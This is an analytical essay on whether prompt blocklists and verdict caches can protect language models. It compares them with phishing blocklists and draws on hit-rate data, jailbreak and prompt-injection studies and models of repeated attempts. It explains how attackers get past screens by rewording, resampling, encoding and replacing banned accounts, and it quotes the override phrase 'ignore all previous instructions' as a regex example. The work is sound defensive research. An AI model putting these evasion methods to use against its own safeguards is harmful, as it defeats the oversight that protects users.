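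A later edition, WildChat-4.8M, covers more recent use. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with 3,199,860 of its conversations, which exclude 1.54 million that the collection's creators had removed as toxic. Deleting exact duplicates left 2,869,082. Removing conversations with frequently repeated seven-word sequences then cut the remaining English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes of activity late in the collection and restricted its main analysis to conversations before September 2024 to avoid most of the automated ones.

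The table uses these counts to show the highest hit rate a cache could have reached, and the mean time per prompt if a classifier that takes half a second checked only the prompts that missed the cache.

| Traffic | What counts as a repeat | Highest hit rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English opening prompts (*FactBench*) | Identical or nearly so | 12.1% | 0.44 s |
| WildChat, 13,197 prompts (Schelpe) | Identical | 5.8% | 0.47 s |
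| The same prompts | Near-duplicate | 31.3% | 0.34 s |
| WildChat, about 990,000 conversations (*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*) | Near-duplicate, looser test | about 47% | 0.26 s |
| WildChat-4.8M, 3.2 million conversations (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*) | Identical conversation | 10.3% | 0.45 s |

A working cache would do worse than this because it has limited space and usually runs on several servers. NVIDIA warns that its verdict cache for NeMo Guardrails sits in each server's memory and disappears when the server restarts. If a load balancer sends requests to ten servers in turn, a prompt can produce a hit only on a server that has already processed it, so a prompt that arrives only three or four times may never produce one. Sending identical prompts to the same server solves this problem, as does a shared store, although the store adds a network request to every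 lookup.

The network trip to a remote cache can matter when the classifier is fast. A lookup saves time on average only if the hit rate multiplied by the classifier's time is greater than the lookup's time (*h* × c_slow > c_fast). *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives 2 milliseconds for a local similarity search and 30 for a remote one. The larger Prompt Guard 2 takes about 92 milliseconds, so the local search needs a hit rate of just over 2 percent to break even and the remote one needs 32 percent. The smaller version takes 19 milliseconds, so the remote search would never save time.

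The same paper gives hit rates of 40 to 60 percent for questions about code and common documentation, and 5 to 15 percent for conversational and specialised questions. It attributes 60 to 70 percent of traffic to the first group, so the overall hit rate would be between about 26 and 47 percent. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites an estimate that about a third of queries are repeated or similar, and *TweakLLM* (2025) found a fairly similar earlier prompt for 40 percent of WildChat queries and 68 percent of LMSYS queries.

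These rates depend heavily on matching prompts that are similar but not identical, which has its own risks for a security screen. *SemanticALLI* (2026) tested 500 prompts and found 194 hits with similarity matching and none with exact matching.

### Programs and agents

Companies also send prompts to models through programming interfaces (APIs), and a single program often sends thousands a day. These prompts look very repetitive. In *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied traffic at Alibaba's cloud service. They found that a program typically keeps the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and adds new material each time, such as the next document to translate.

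A verdict cache benefits little from this kind of repetition. A new document changes the hash of the whole prompt, so it matches nothing in the cache. The screen might reasonably skip the operator's fixed instructions, but it still has to check the document, where an indirect injection would be.

This is easy to miss because providers report high hit rates for a different kind of cache. A prefix cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for the opening of a prompt, so the model can reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. Wang and colleagues calculated that an unlimited prefix cache could reuse 54 percent of the work in API traffic and 62 percent in chat. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports prefix hit rates as high as 80 to 90 percent for a chat service, a coding agent and a customer service system, also at Alibaba.

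*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these hits to continued conversations. It analysed 6.12 billion requests to one platform and found that most reused either almost none of their input or almost all of it. A request that continues a conversation repeats everything said so far and adds a new message at the end. A prefix cache can reuse the old part, but a security screen has to check the new message, so a request with a 95 percent prefix hit may still miss the verdict cache completely.

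Material that agents retrieve with tools looks more promising. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of traffic from deployed agents. In a question-answering agent, the 27 percent of distinct search queries that appeared in more than one session accounted for 67.3 percent of 373,678 searches. In an office assistant, 24 percent of distinct URLs accounted for 64 percent of 4,389 page fetches. These figures imply that a cache that kept its entries for the full day could have answered about 55 percent of the searches and 53 percent of the fetches. *ToolCaching* (2026) similarly found that more than 40 percent of tool calls in a film-recommendation dataset were repeats.

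A cache that must keep its contents fresh does less well. With a ten-minute limit, it eliminated 35.2 percent of repeated searches (about 19 percent of all searches) and 11.65 percent of repeated fetches.

A verdict cache could keep its entries longer if it used a hash of the retrieved text as the key. The agent would still fetch the page each time, but if the text hadn't changed, the old verdict would apply. The hit rate would then depend on how often pages change in trivial ways. A page that displays the current time or a rotating advertisement produces a new hash on nearly every visit, even if its article hasn't changed.

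### Copied attacks

*WildChat* reported that many of the jailbreak prompts in its logs were exact copies of ones circulating online. It examined the seven most prominent, and moderation software flagged 71.16 percent of the replies to the most successful one. A short blocklist of popular jailbreaks would have helped protect the chatbots of 2023.

Someone compiling a blocklist might also have had time to add a jailbreak before it spread. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced families of jailbreaks that usually began on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. But some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Collections of public jailbreaks therefore overstate how much a blocklist would catch, because they leave out prompts that stayed private.

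Even public jailbreaks were often incomplete prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024 and ranked jailbreaks by users' votes. The site collected general-purpose templates, to which each user added a harmful request. An exact key for the whole prompt matches only if somebody has already used the same template with the same request. A blocklist would need 100,000 entries to cover every combination of 100 templates and 1,000 requests. It would need only 100 entries if the screen could find a template inside a longer prompt, but that requires pattern matching rather than an exact key.

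More recent evidence on copying concerns indirect injections. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs and two other sources for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and grouped them into 363 templates. Of these, 54 covered 95 percent of the instances and 144 appeared only once.

The search itself probably produced some of this concentration, so the result is less favourable to blocklists than it sounds. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases and variations of them, so their data would not include an injection in unfamiliar wording. Some templates also have high counts because a few websites repeat them many times. One appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts, whereas another appeared 1,023 times across 1,018 hosts. An agent that never visited those two hosts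 would gain nothing from having the first template on its list.

The common injections weren't especially dangerous. The most frequent template was an instruction to return random numbers, and website owners used thousands of the injections to detect bots or protect their content. Only 13 of the 15,387 were attempts to extract data. A list could block 95 percent of these injections and still miss most of those that would do serious harm.

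### Exact keys and text normalisation

An exact match means that the screen has already classified the same text, but even an extra space prevents one. Normalisation reduces this problem by converting trivial variants to a standard form before hashing. NVIDIA's cache normalises only spacing. Khodayari and colleagues normalised much more when they grouped injections, converting text to lower case, removing punctuation, and replacing numbers and random strings with placeholders.

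Each step catches some variants but can also merge prompts that deserve different verdicts.

| Step | Variants it catches | Different texts it can merge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse spaces and line breaks | The same prompt pasted from an email and from a web page | Programs in which indentation changes the meaning |
| Convert to lower case | "STOP" and "Stop" | Encoded messages in which capitals matter |
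| Remove punctuation | A question with and without its question mark | "10.5" and "105" |
| Normalise Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters | Full-width and ordinary letters, or an accented letter stored as one character or two | "x²" and "x2", under the broader form of normalisation |
| Replace numbers with a placeholder | Requests for 5 and for 50 random numbers | Questions about a safe dose and a fatal one |

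Standard Unicode normalisation doesn't merge letters from different alphabets that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Merging them requires a separate table of look-alike characters.

The mistakes in the last column have different consequences for the blocklist and the cache. If a harmless prompt gets the same key as a listed attack, the screen blocks it and annoys the user. If an attack gets the same key as a harmless prompt in the cache, it reaches the model unchecked. A screen can therefore normalise heavily when it searches the blocklist, but it should use a stricter key for stored safe verdicts. The stricter key limits the saving, because safe verdicts account for nearly all the hits.

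No step in the table recognises a prompt if someone has replaced a word with a synonym. Schelpe's gap between 5.81 and 31.32 percent probably includes both trivial variants and templates with new words, so normalisation would recover only part of it.

### When the same words need a new verdict

The right verdict on a prompt can depend on the conversation so far, any attached files and the system prompt. "Summarise the attached file" is probably one of the most common requests that office assistants receive, and whether it is safe depends on the file. A question about the maximum dose of a drug might be routine in a hospital's system but not allowed in a homework helper for children.

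Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, studied the closely related question of whether a model can reuse a stored answer in a new conversation. They found that this depends on the history of both conversations, and that embedding similarity between the requests and histories predicts it poorly. On five sets of conversations, its predictions scored between 0.62 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

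Verdicts are probably easier to reuse than answers, because two conversations that need different answers may both be harmless. But an attacker could look for cases where a reused verdict would be wrong, for example by building up a harmful request over several messages and ending with one the cache has marked as safe.

The obvious solution is to include the context in the key by hashing the system prompt, the conversation and any attached files together with the latest message. The hit rate then becomes

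*h*(full key) = *h*(message) × P(same context, given the same message)

where the last term is the share of message hits for which the stored context also matches. If 30 percent of messages match and a tenth of those have the same context, the hit rate falls to 3 percent. With a half-second classifier, that saves an average of 15 milliseconds per prompt.

For an opening message with no attachments, the context is only the system prompt, so including it in the lookup key may prevent few matches. The duplicate counts for LMSYS-Chat-1M come from opening messages, so they tend to overstate how often messages in general would match. In Alibaba's chat traffic, 47 percent of ordinary text requests continued an earlier conversation, and keys that included that conversation would rarely match anything.

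System prompts can also change often. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* notes that agents' system messages include reminders of the date and time, memories, and session settings. If the key includes all of this text, a new timestamp alone causes a miss. The operator could leave the timestamp out, but would have to decide whether each such field could affect the verdict. The key should also include the version of the classifier and its policy. Otherwise, the cache will keep returning the old classifier's mistakes after the operator has replaced that classifier.

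Including more of the conversation in the cache key lowers the hit rate less for narrow services, because their conversations follow similar paths. Atalar and colleagues tested their own method on conversations about mathematics tutoring and cinema tickets. The method used feedback to learn when a stored answer could acceptably be reused. With 1,000 stored entries, it avoided 35 to 41 percent of the cost of generating answers, compared with at most 22 to 25 percent for earlier methods. A ticket-booking assistant might therefore get a worthwhile hit rate from a cache that would be nearly useless for a general chatbot.

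## What changes when the attack is reworded on every attempt?

Most repetition in chat logs comes from people and programs that have no reason to avoid matching an earlier prompt. An attacker wants to avoid a match, and can often do so by changing a few words.

Attackers' ability to reword every attempt is the main argument against applying the phishing record to language models. A phishing blocklist is useful even when it is hours late, because the same URL keeps drawing victims, a new URL costs the phisher something, and the phisher needs many victims. Someone who rewords a jailbreak on every attempt reuses nothing and needs almost no money or effort to produce the next version. They may need only one success, and they usually learn within seconds whether an attempt worked. The argument is strong for this kind of attacker but weaker for others.

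### Listing delay and key mismatch

A blocklist can miss an attack because the entry is added too late (listing delay) or because the attack's key differs from the one on the list (key mismatch). Adding entries faster helps only with listing delay.

A late blocklist entry for a phishing URL is still useful because people keep clicking the link. *Emerging Phishing Trends and Effectiveness of the Anti-Phishing Landing Page* (2014) counted 3,613,410 hits on 10,833 URLs whose phishing sites were already offline, or about 334 per URL. Some of the hits may have come from crawlers, but a blocklist entry made when each site went offline would have been in time for all of them. Google moved to live checks to reduce delay.

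Suppose an attacker uses each key *m* times and the list adds it immediately after the first use. The list can stop at most *m* − 1 of the *m* uses, a share of 1 − 1/*m*. That is nearly all the visits to a phishing URL that draws thousands, but none of the attempts when the attacker rewords the prompt every time, because *m* is then 1. Faster updates can't help, because the example already assumes no delay.

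The only way to raise *m* is to make several wordings share a key. Keyword filters do this crudely, but *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that attackers easily get around them by paraphrasing. Matching wordings by similarity is a more serious attempt.

An exact-match list does stop one simple attack, resending the same prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request they refuse once may succeed later. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023. None succeeded on a single attempt, according to an automated judge that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. When they sent each request 100 times without changing a word, the judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, since the judge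 had 100 chances per request to wrongly flag an answer.

A screen that stored a harmful verdict after the first attempt would have blocked the other 99, while one that stored a mistaken safe verdict would have let them all through. The list therefore mainly forces a determined attacker to change the text, and how much protection that gives depends on how hard the text is to change.

### The price of a new key

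Once a phishing URL is on a blocklist, the phisher needs a new address and somewhere to host the page, and has to send the new link to people. Sending it probably costs more than the address and hosting, because the emails already sent still contain the old link. A jailbreaker only has to reword a sentence, since the prompt goes straight to the model and doesn't need to be mailed to anyone.

Phishers can also create new URLs easily, and some of the campaigns in *Sunrise to Sunset* gave each visitor a different one. Cofense, which sells phishing protection, reports in *The New Era of Phishing* (2026) that 76 percent of the initial URLs in phishing attacks in 2025 had not appeared in any other campaign against its customers. It also found that 82 percent of malicious files had unique hashes, even where the harmful contents were the same. Cofense attributes this variety to generative AI. A list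 of exact URLs or file hashes can miss these attacks for much the same reason that a list of exact prompts can miss reworded ones.

But 94 percent of the network addresses behind those unique URLs appeared more than once. The phishers varied the URLs, which cost them little, and reused the servers, which cost more. A defender can block the server instead of the URL, but this can also cut off legitimate websites, as blocking a whole domain can. The 94 percent figure therefore doesn't measure what share of attacks a defender could safely block this way. Cofense has a commercial interest in the claim that exact matching no longer works.

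A prompt has no equivalent of the phishing site's server, because the attacker can change any part of the text with roughly the same small effort. The identifiers a blocklist could match that are harder to change are outside the prompt, in the account that sends it, the payment method and the network connection.

A reworded attack still has to work. If one rewrite in a hundred succeeds, an attacker needs a hundred rewrites on average to find one that works, which takes little effort if software does the rewriting. An attacker whose working jailbreak was blocked can also start from that text, which probably makes the next success easier to find than the first.

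### How many successes the attacker needs

Phishing usually depends on volume. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, only a small share of visitors to phishing pages later suffered fraud, so a phisher needed many visitors to make money. Each visit was also a chance for someone to notice the page. Early victims were still harmed, but the warning they produced could protect later visitors.

A person who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs the model to answer only once. Adding the prompt to the blocklist afterward doesn't undo that answer, and the new entry protects no one if nobody sends that wording again.

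Some misuse of language models does need volume, however. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that used more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to train their own models on Claude's answers. These were not jailbreaks, and a single prompt could look harmless. Anthropic detected the campaigns from a pattern that included tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An attacker who needs thousands of successes gives the defender as many chances to find such a pattern, even if no two prompts are identical.

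Indirect injections can resemble phishing more closely. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic points out that one text planted in a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker doesn't have to choose the targets. If the text stays the same, somebody who notices the first agent's mistake can protect the others.

### What the attacker learns from a failure

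A jailbreaker normally sees a refusal within seconds. When classifiers flag a prompt to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system either refuses it or passes it to a less capable model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that users receive a message when the weaker model takes over, so an attacker can tell that the prompt was flagged and try a different wording.

Hiding the block would remove this feedback, but it would also harm honest users. A researcher whose harmless request triggers a hidden safeguard gets a worse answer and doesn't know why. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic at first planned to limit the model's help with building frontier AI systems without telling the user. It reversed the decision within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction.

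Phishers get feedback too, since they can open their own page in a browser and see whether a warning appears, but by the time one does, they have usually sent the emails. Someone who plants an injection in a web page gets even less feedback, because agents that ignore it normally send nothing back. The attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent first, but only if the agent is publicly available and the attacker can guess how the target has set it up.

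### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (*p* = 0.01), an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. Adding each failed wording to a blocklist doesn't change these odds, because it removes one prompt from a practically unlimited supply and the next wording still has a 1 percent chance. A better classifier lowers *p*, and halving a small *p* roughly doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs.

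Recent tests give some idea of realistic rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker and 3.77 percent of indirect ones. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 on coding tasks, 0.56 percent of indirect injections succeeded. The table applies the formula to these rates. The tests used different attacks, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

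| Success rate per attempt | Source of the rate | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | 1,386 | 5,990 |
| 0.56% | Claude Opus 5, indirect injections in coding | 124 | 534 |
| 1% | The example above | 69 | 299 |
| 3.77% | GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections | 19 | 78 |

The same formula helps to interpret a run of failed attacks. After one AI assistant withstood 6,000 injection attempts, Willison (2026) warned that this was no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Even if all the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That upper bound does not apply to an attacker with better methods.

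### Where independence fails

Nguyen and colleagues point out that real attempts are not independent draws with the same *p*, and the formula's error can be large. In the coding test of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. At a success rate of 0.56 percent per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in 67 percent of the scenarios, or about 27, but Anthropic found successes in 13. The older Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03 percent of attempts when it could reason before acting. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in practically all 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 23.

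The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 10 percent of the time and the other nine never do. The average *p* is still 0.01, but the attacker can break at most a tenth of the requests, however many attempts it makes. The formula would predict 63 percent after a hundred attempts. Whenever *p* varies between requests, using the average in the formula overstates the share the attacker will break.

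The formula's error grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which an attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. The formula gives 38 percent for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99 percent for a hundred.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single *p* with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how *p* varies from one request to another. The curve has two parameters, α and β, and for large *n* the share of requests broken is approximately

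1 − *C* × *n*^(−α)

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the average *p* is about 9 percent. The simple formula makes success after a hundred attempts almost certain. The Beta model gives about 74 percent, rising to 89 percent after a thousand, because the requests that remain are the difficult ones. After fitting the model to a hundred attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at a thousand with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

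*Escaping Alignment* (2026) agrees that more attempts break more requests but disputes the exact shape of this curve. Its model has fewer requests with a *p* extremely close to zero, so an attacker with a very large number of attempts would eventually do better than Feng and colleagues predict.

An attacker who learns from each refusal can also raise *p*, and the simple formula would then understate the attacker's chance of success. Evidence on current models suggests that this effect is limited. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested an automated attack that refines its prompt in steps. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and few came after the third. Early successes weaken a defence that relies on limiting attempts, since an attacker with an easy request may succeed before any limit applies.

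### Account bans and rate limits

A provider whose blocklist can't match the reworded prompts can still reduce *n*, the number of attempts. A rate limit of 20 prompts an hour spreads 300 attempts over 15 hours. This gives the provider time to notice the account, though it doesn't stop a patient attacker by itself.

A ban can end the series. Suppose that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability *b*. The chance that an account succeeds before the provider bans it is then

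*p* / (*p* + *b*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05, that is about 17 percent, and the attacker needs six accounts on average. If *b* rises to 0.5, it falls to 2 percent, and the attacker needs about 50. The attacker now has to pay for new accounts as well as reword the attack, so the provider has tied the attack to a key that costs more to replace.

Banning users for failed attempts works only if those attempts are detected as attacks. A blocklist doesn't match new wordings, so the evidence for a ban has to come from a classifier. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that judging a user's whole history catches more misuse than judging single prompts, provided the user keeps a stable account.

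Attackers with money can replace their accounts. The three companies in Anthropic's description of distillation used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. Anthropic could still connect accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses and timing. A lone jailbreaker is unlikely to have 20,000 accounts but may well have six.

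Providers already ban accounts on a large scale. According to its Transparency Hub (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so we can't tell from them how many bans followed jailbreak attempts. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. With a higher *b*, a provider would catch attackers sooner but also ban more people whose harmless prompts look suspicious.

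Banning accounts doesn't help much against an indirect injection, because the account that sends the text to the model belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not have one.

### Which phishing lessons still hold

The argument from rewording is correct about attackers who can write new jailbreaks and keep trying. But many people in the WildChat logs only copied jailbreaks, and a published jailbreak reaches people who could not have written it. Blocking the prompt may end their attempt, or at least make them wait for someone to publish another. A blocklist can protect against this group much as it protects against a phishing URL, as long as its key still matches after each user adds a different harmful request.

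The comparison with phishing therefore depends on whether attackers reuse the same text. The table assumes that people who copy a jailbreak don't edit it, and that whoever plants an injection uses the same text for every agent. If the injection varies from page to page, the blocklist keys again fail to match.

| Lesson from phishing | Copied jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks | Injections aimed at many agents |
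|---|---|---|---|
| A late entry still protects later targets | Yes, if the key matches the copied part | No, the next attempt has a new key | Yes, for agents that have not read the text yet |
| Faster listing prevents more harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| A new key costs the attacker something | Yes, for people who can't write their own | Very little | Some, because the attacker has to plant the new text |
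| Early successes produce a warning for others | Yes, if the provider detects them | Rarely, and one success may be enough | Yes, if a victim or the provider notices |
| The attacker learns too late to adjust | No, but a copier may not know how to adjust | No, a refusal takes seconds | Often, unless the attacker can test on a similar agent |
| Blocking a more expensive key helps | Yes, through account bans | Partly, until the attacker gets another account | Yes, through the page or site, but not through account bans |

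## Can looser matching catch reworded attacks?

A blocklist can recognise a reworded attack only if its matching ignores the change in wording. Near-duplicate matching does this by also matching inputs that are similar to a listed one. It catches more reworded attacks than exact matching does, but it also flags innocent prompts, and often no setting separates them from the attacks.

### Looser kinds of key

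A regular expression is a pattern that can match many different strings. For example, one could match "ignore" followed within five words by "instructions". It would catch "ignore all previous instructions" but miss "disregard what you were told". It would also match an email that says "please ignore the assembly instructions in the box". *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, points out that rules like this may fail on new techniques that depart from known patterns.

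A fuzzy hash, unlike an ordinary one, gives similar texts the same or similar values. Simple versions compare short runs of characters or words, so they can still match a text after a few edits but not after a full paraphrase.

Embeddings cope better with paraphrases because they represent meaning. A screen usually compares two embeddings, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

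Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The screen reports a match when the similarity reaches a chosen threshold. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* recommends adjusting the threshold to the false-positive rate the operator can accept.

A list can also store descriptions of attacks. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025), the screen reduces each prompt to its "essence", a short account of the strategy behind it, and compares the embedding of that account with those of known attacks. Prompts without a match go on to a classifier. Two jailbreaks with no words in common could match this way, but summarising every prompt before the lookup is probably much slower than computing a hash.

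Finally, a screen can group similar queries into clusters and judge each new query together with the earlier ones in its cluster.

### One listed prompt and three others

Suppose a blocklist contains one prompt, which asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The table shows how lowering the threshold affects that prompt, a rewording of it, and an innocent question on the same subject. The similarity scores are invented for illustration.

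| Prompt | Similarity to the listed prompt | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi without the password?" (listed) | 1.00 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "What's a way onto the network next door if nobody gave me the key?" (rewording) | 0.82 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| "How do I stop my neighbour from using my wifi?" (innocent) | 0.71 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

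A threshold of 0.80 works for all three of these prompts. But another innocent question, "How do I get into my own wifi without the password?", differs from the listed prompt by one word and might well score 0.93. Any threshold low enough to catch the rewording would then block this question too.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about caches that reuse a model's answers in *Similarity Is Not Validity*. If a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one. They note that adding a condition to a question can change the correct answer while hardly changing the question's embedding. A better way of comparing embeddings may help, but it can't recover a distinction that the embeddings have lost.

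Matching by shared words would do even worse in the wifi example. The listed prompt and its rewording share only one of their 23 distinct words, "the", an overlap of about 4 percent. The listed prompt and the question about stopping the neighbour share 5 of their 15 distinct words, or 33 percent.

The rarity of attacks adds to the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, derive a lower bound on false matches that also applies to a blocklist. If an entry matches a share *r* of all prompts, and only a share *q* of prompts are really attacks of that kind, then the share of its matches that are wrong is at least

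1 − *q*/*r*

Suppose a loose blocklist entry matches one prompt in 1,000, but only one prompt in 10,000 is the attack it was meant to catch. Then at least 90 percent of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

### Rapid Response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is the closest experiment to a blocklist of attack types. It tested whether a defence could stop a whole class of jailbreaks after its operator had seen only one or a few examples.

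The researchers used six published attack strategies, including refining a prompt automatically, encoding the request, and building up to it over several messages. They ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to get training examples and on another 100 to test the defences. For a harder test, they altered each strategy, for example by changing the encoding or the story around the request, and ran the altered version on a further 100.

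One example is very little to learn from, so the team had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write variants that applied the same strategy to other harmful requests. The model made 1,000 attempts per strategy. All five defences used these variants, along with ordinary prompts from WildChat as examples of harmless traffic.

| Defence | How it used the known attacks and variants | Performance on altered attacks |
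|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A model wrote a pattern for each one and revised it if it missed the attack or matched a harmless prompt | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Embeddings | A simple statistical classifier learned to separate their embeddings from those of harmless prompts | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Guard with examples | A guard (a model that screens prompts) saw the five most similar attacks alongside each new prompt | Lost less than regular expressions or embeddings |
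| Fine-tuned guard | The same guard received further training on them | Best of the five |
| Defensive prompt | The system added a reminder, written for a similar attack, to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

With one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered ones, averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Regular expressions also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the original strategies, but they were much less effective on the altered ones.

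If an attack used to work half the time, the fine-tuned guard would cut its success rate to 0.2 percent for the original strategy and 3.2 percent for an altered one. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 347 of them for an even chance of success with the original strategy, but only 22 with the altered one. Both are large improvements, but someone with software that rewrites prompts could easily make 22 attempts.

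Most of the guard's improvement depended on the generated variants. When the training data only repeated the observed examples, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12 percent. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, it fell to about 1.3 percent. The same variants reduced the success rate against regular expressions and embeddings by only about half.

All five defences refused more harmless WildChat prompts than the original system did, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues had adjusted its threshold after training to keep refusals at their earlier level, and they acknowledge that part of its good result probably came from training on WildChat prompts, which the original guard had most likely never seen. An operator whose users write differently from WildChat users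 might see more false positives.

The experiment relies on somebody identifying successful jailbreaks afterwards, for example by reviewing the model's answers with a slower method. Phishing blocklists have the same discovery problem, and the benchmark doesn't measure how long discovery takes. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may not be enough on its own where one harmful answer can cause serious damage. The altered attacks were prepared in advance, so the results don't show how well the guard would work against someone who kept probing it.

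The best defence here is a guard that learns from the known attacks during training and then judges each prompt without looking anything up, so it is not really a blocklist. The list still matters, but mainly as training data for the slow classifier.

### Guards and lists that keep learning

Later work supports retraining, at least against publicly shared attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 percent of attacks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut misses from 4 percent to 0.3 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The method worked because public jailbreaks changed gradually. It assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

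The security company Sangfor has used a similar process in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains a small guard. A typical round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In the first two months, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples.

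Harmless training examples help a guard distinguish attacks from prompts that only resemble them. Before one update, Sangfor's guard caught 97.4 percent of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9 percent of harmless ones, so it was reacting largely to the role-play itself. After training on both kinds, it caught 97.7 percent of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7 percent of the harmless ones. A list of attacks contains no harmless examples, so a screen that only measures resemblance to the list can't learn the difference.

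Ming and colleagues argue that defences that store past attacks generalise weakly to variants. Tests of *GuardrailAgent*, which first checks prompts for similarity to known jailbreaks, partly support this. It caught every prompt from four attacks that use fixed templates, but only 70 to 91 percent of those from two methods that repeatedly reword a prompt. The system also checks for known attack strategies and screens the model's answers. The figures include these checks, so the similarity list alone may have caught fewer. Swapping in synonyms to reduce similarity got more prompts past the list, but the strategy check kept the overall detection rate high.

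The system can build up its list quickly. Starting with an empty list, it added attacks that its input check missed but its output check caught. After about 90 attacks, the input check's detection rate had risen from 3 to 80 percent. An attack that both checks miss is not added, so the system, like Rapid Response, depends on attacks being discovered.

*GuardrailAgent* blocked 1.6 percent of harmless test prompts, mostly because they resembled stored attacks. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, blocked 0.1 percent but caught far fewer jailbreaks. If 1 percent of 10,000 prompts were attacks and the test rates held, *GuardrailAgent* would block about 94 of the 100 attacks and 158 harmless prompts. Its input check was also slower than a quick lookup, averaging 6.8 seconds, most of it spent waiting for language models to reply over the network.

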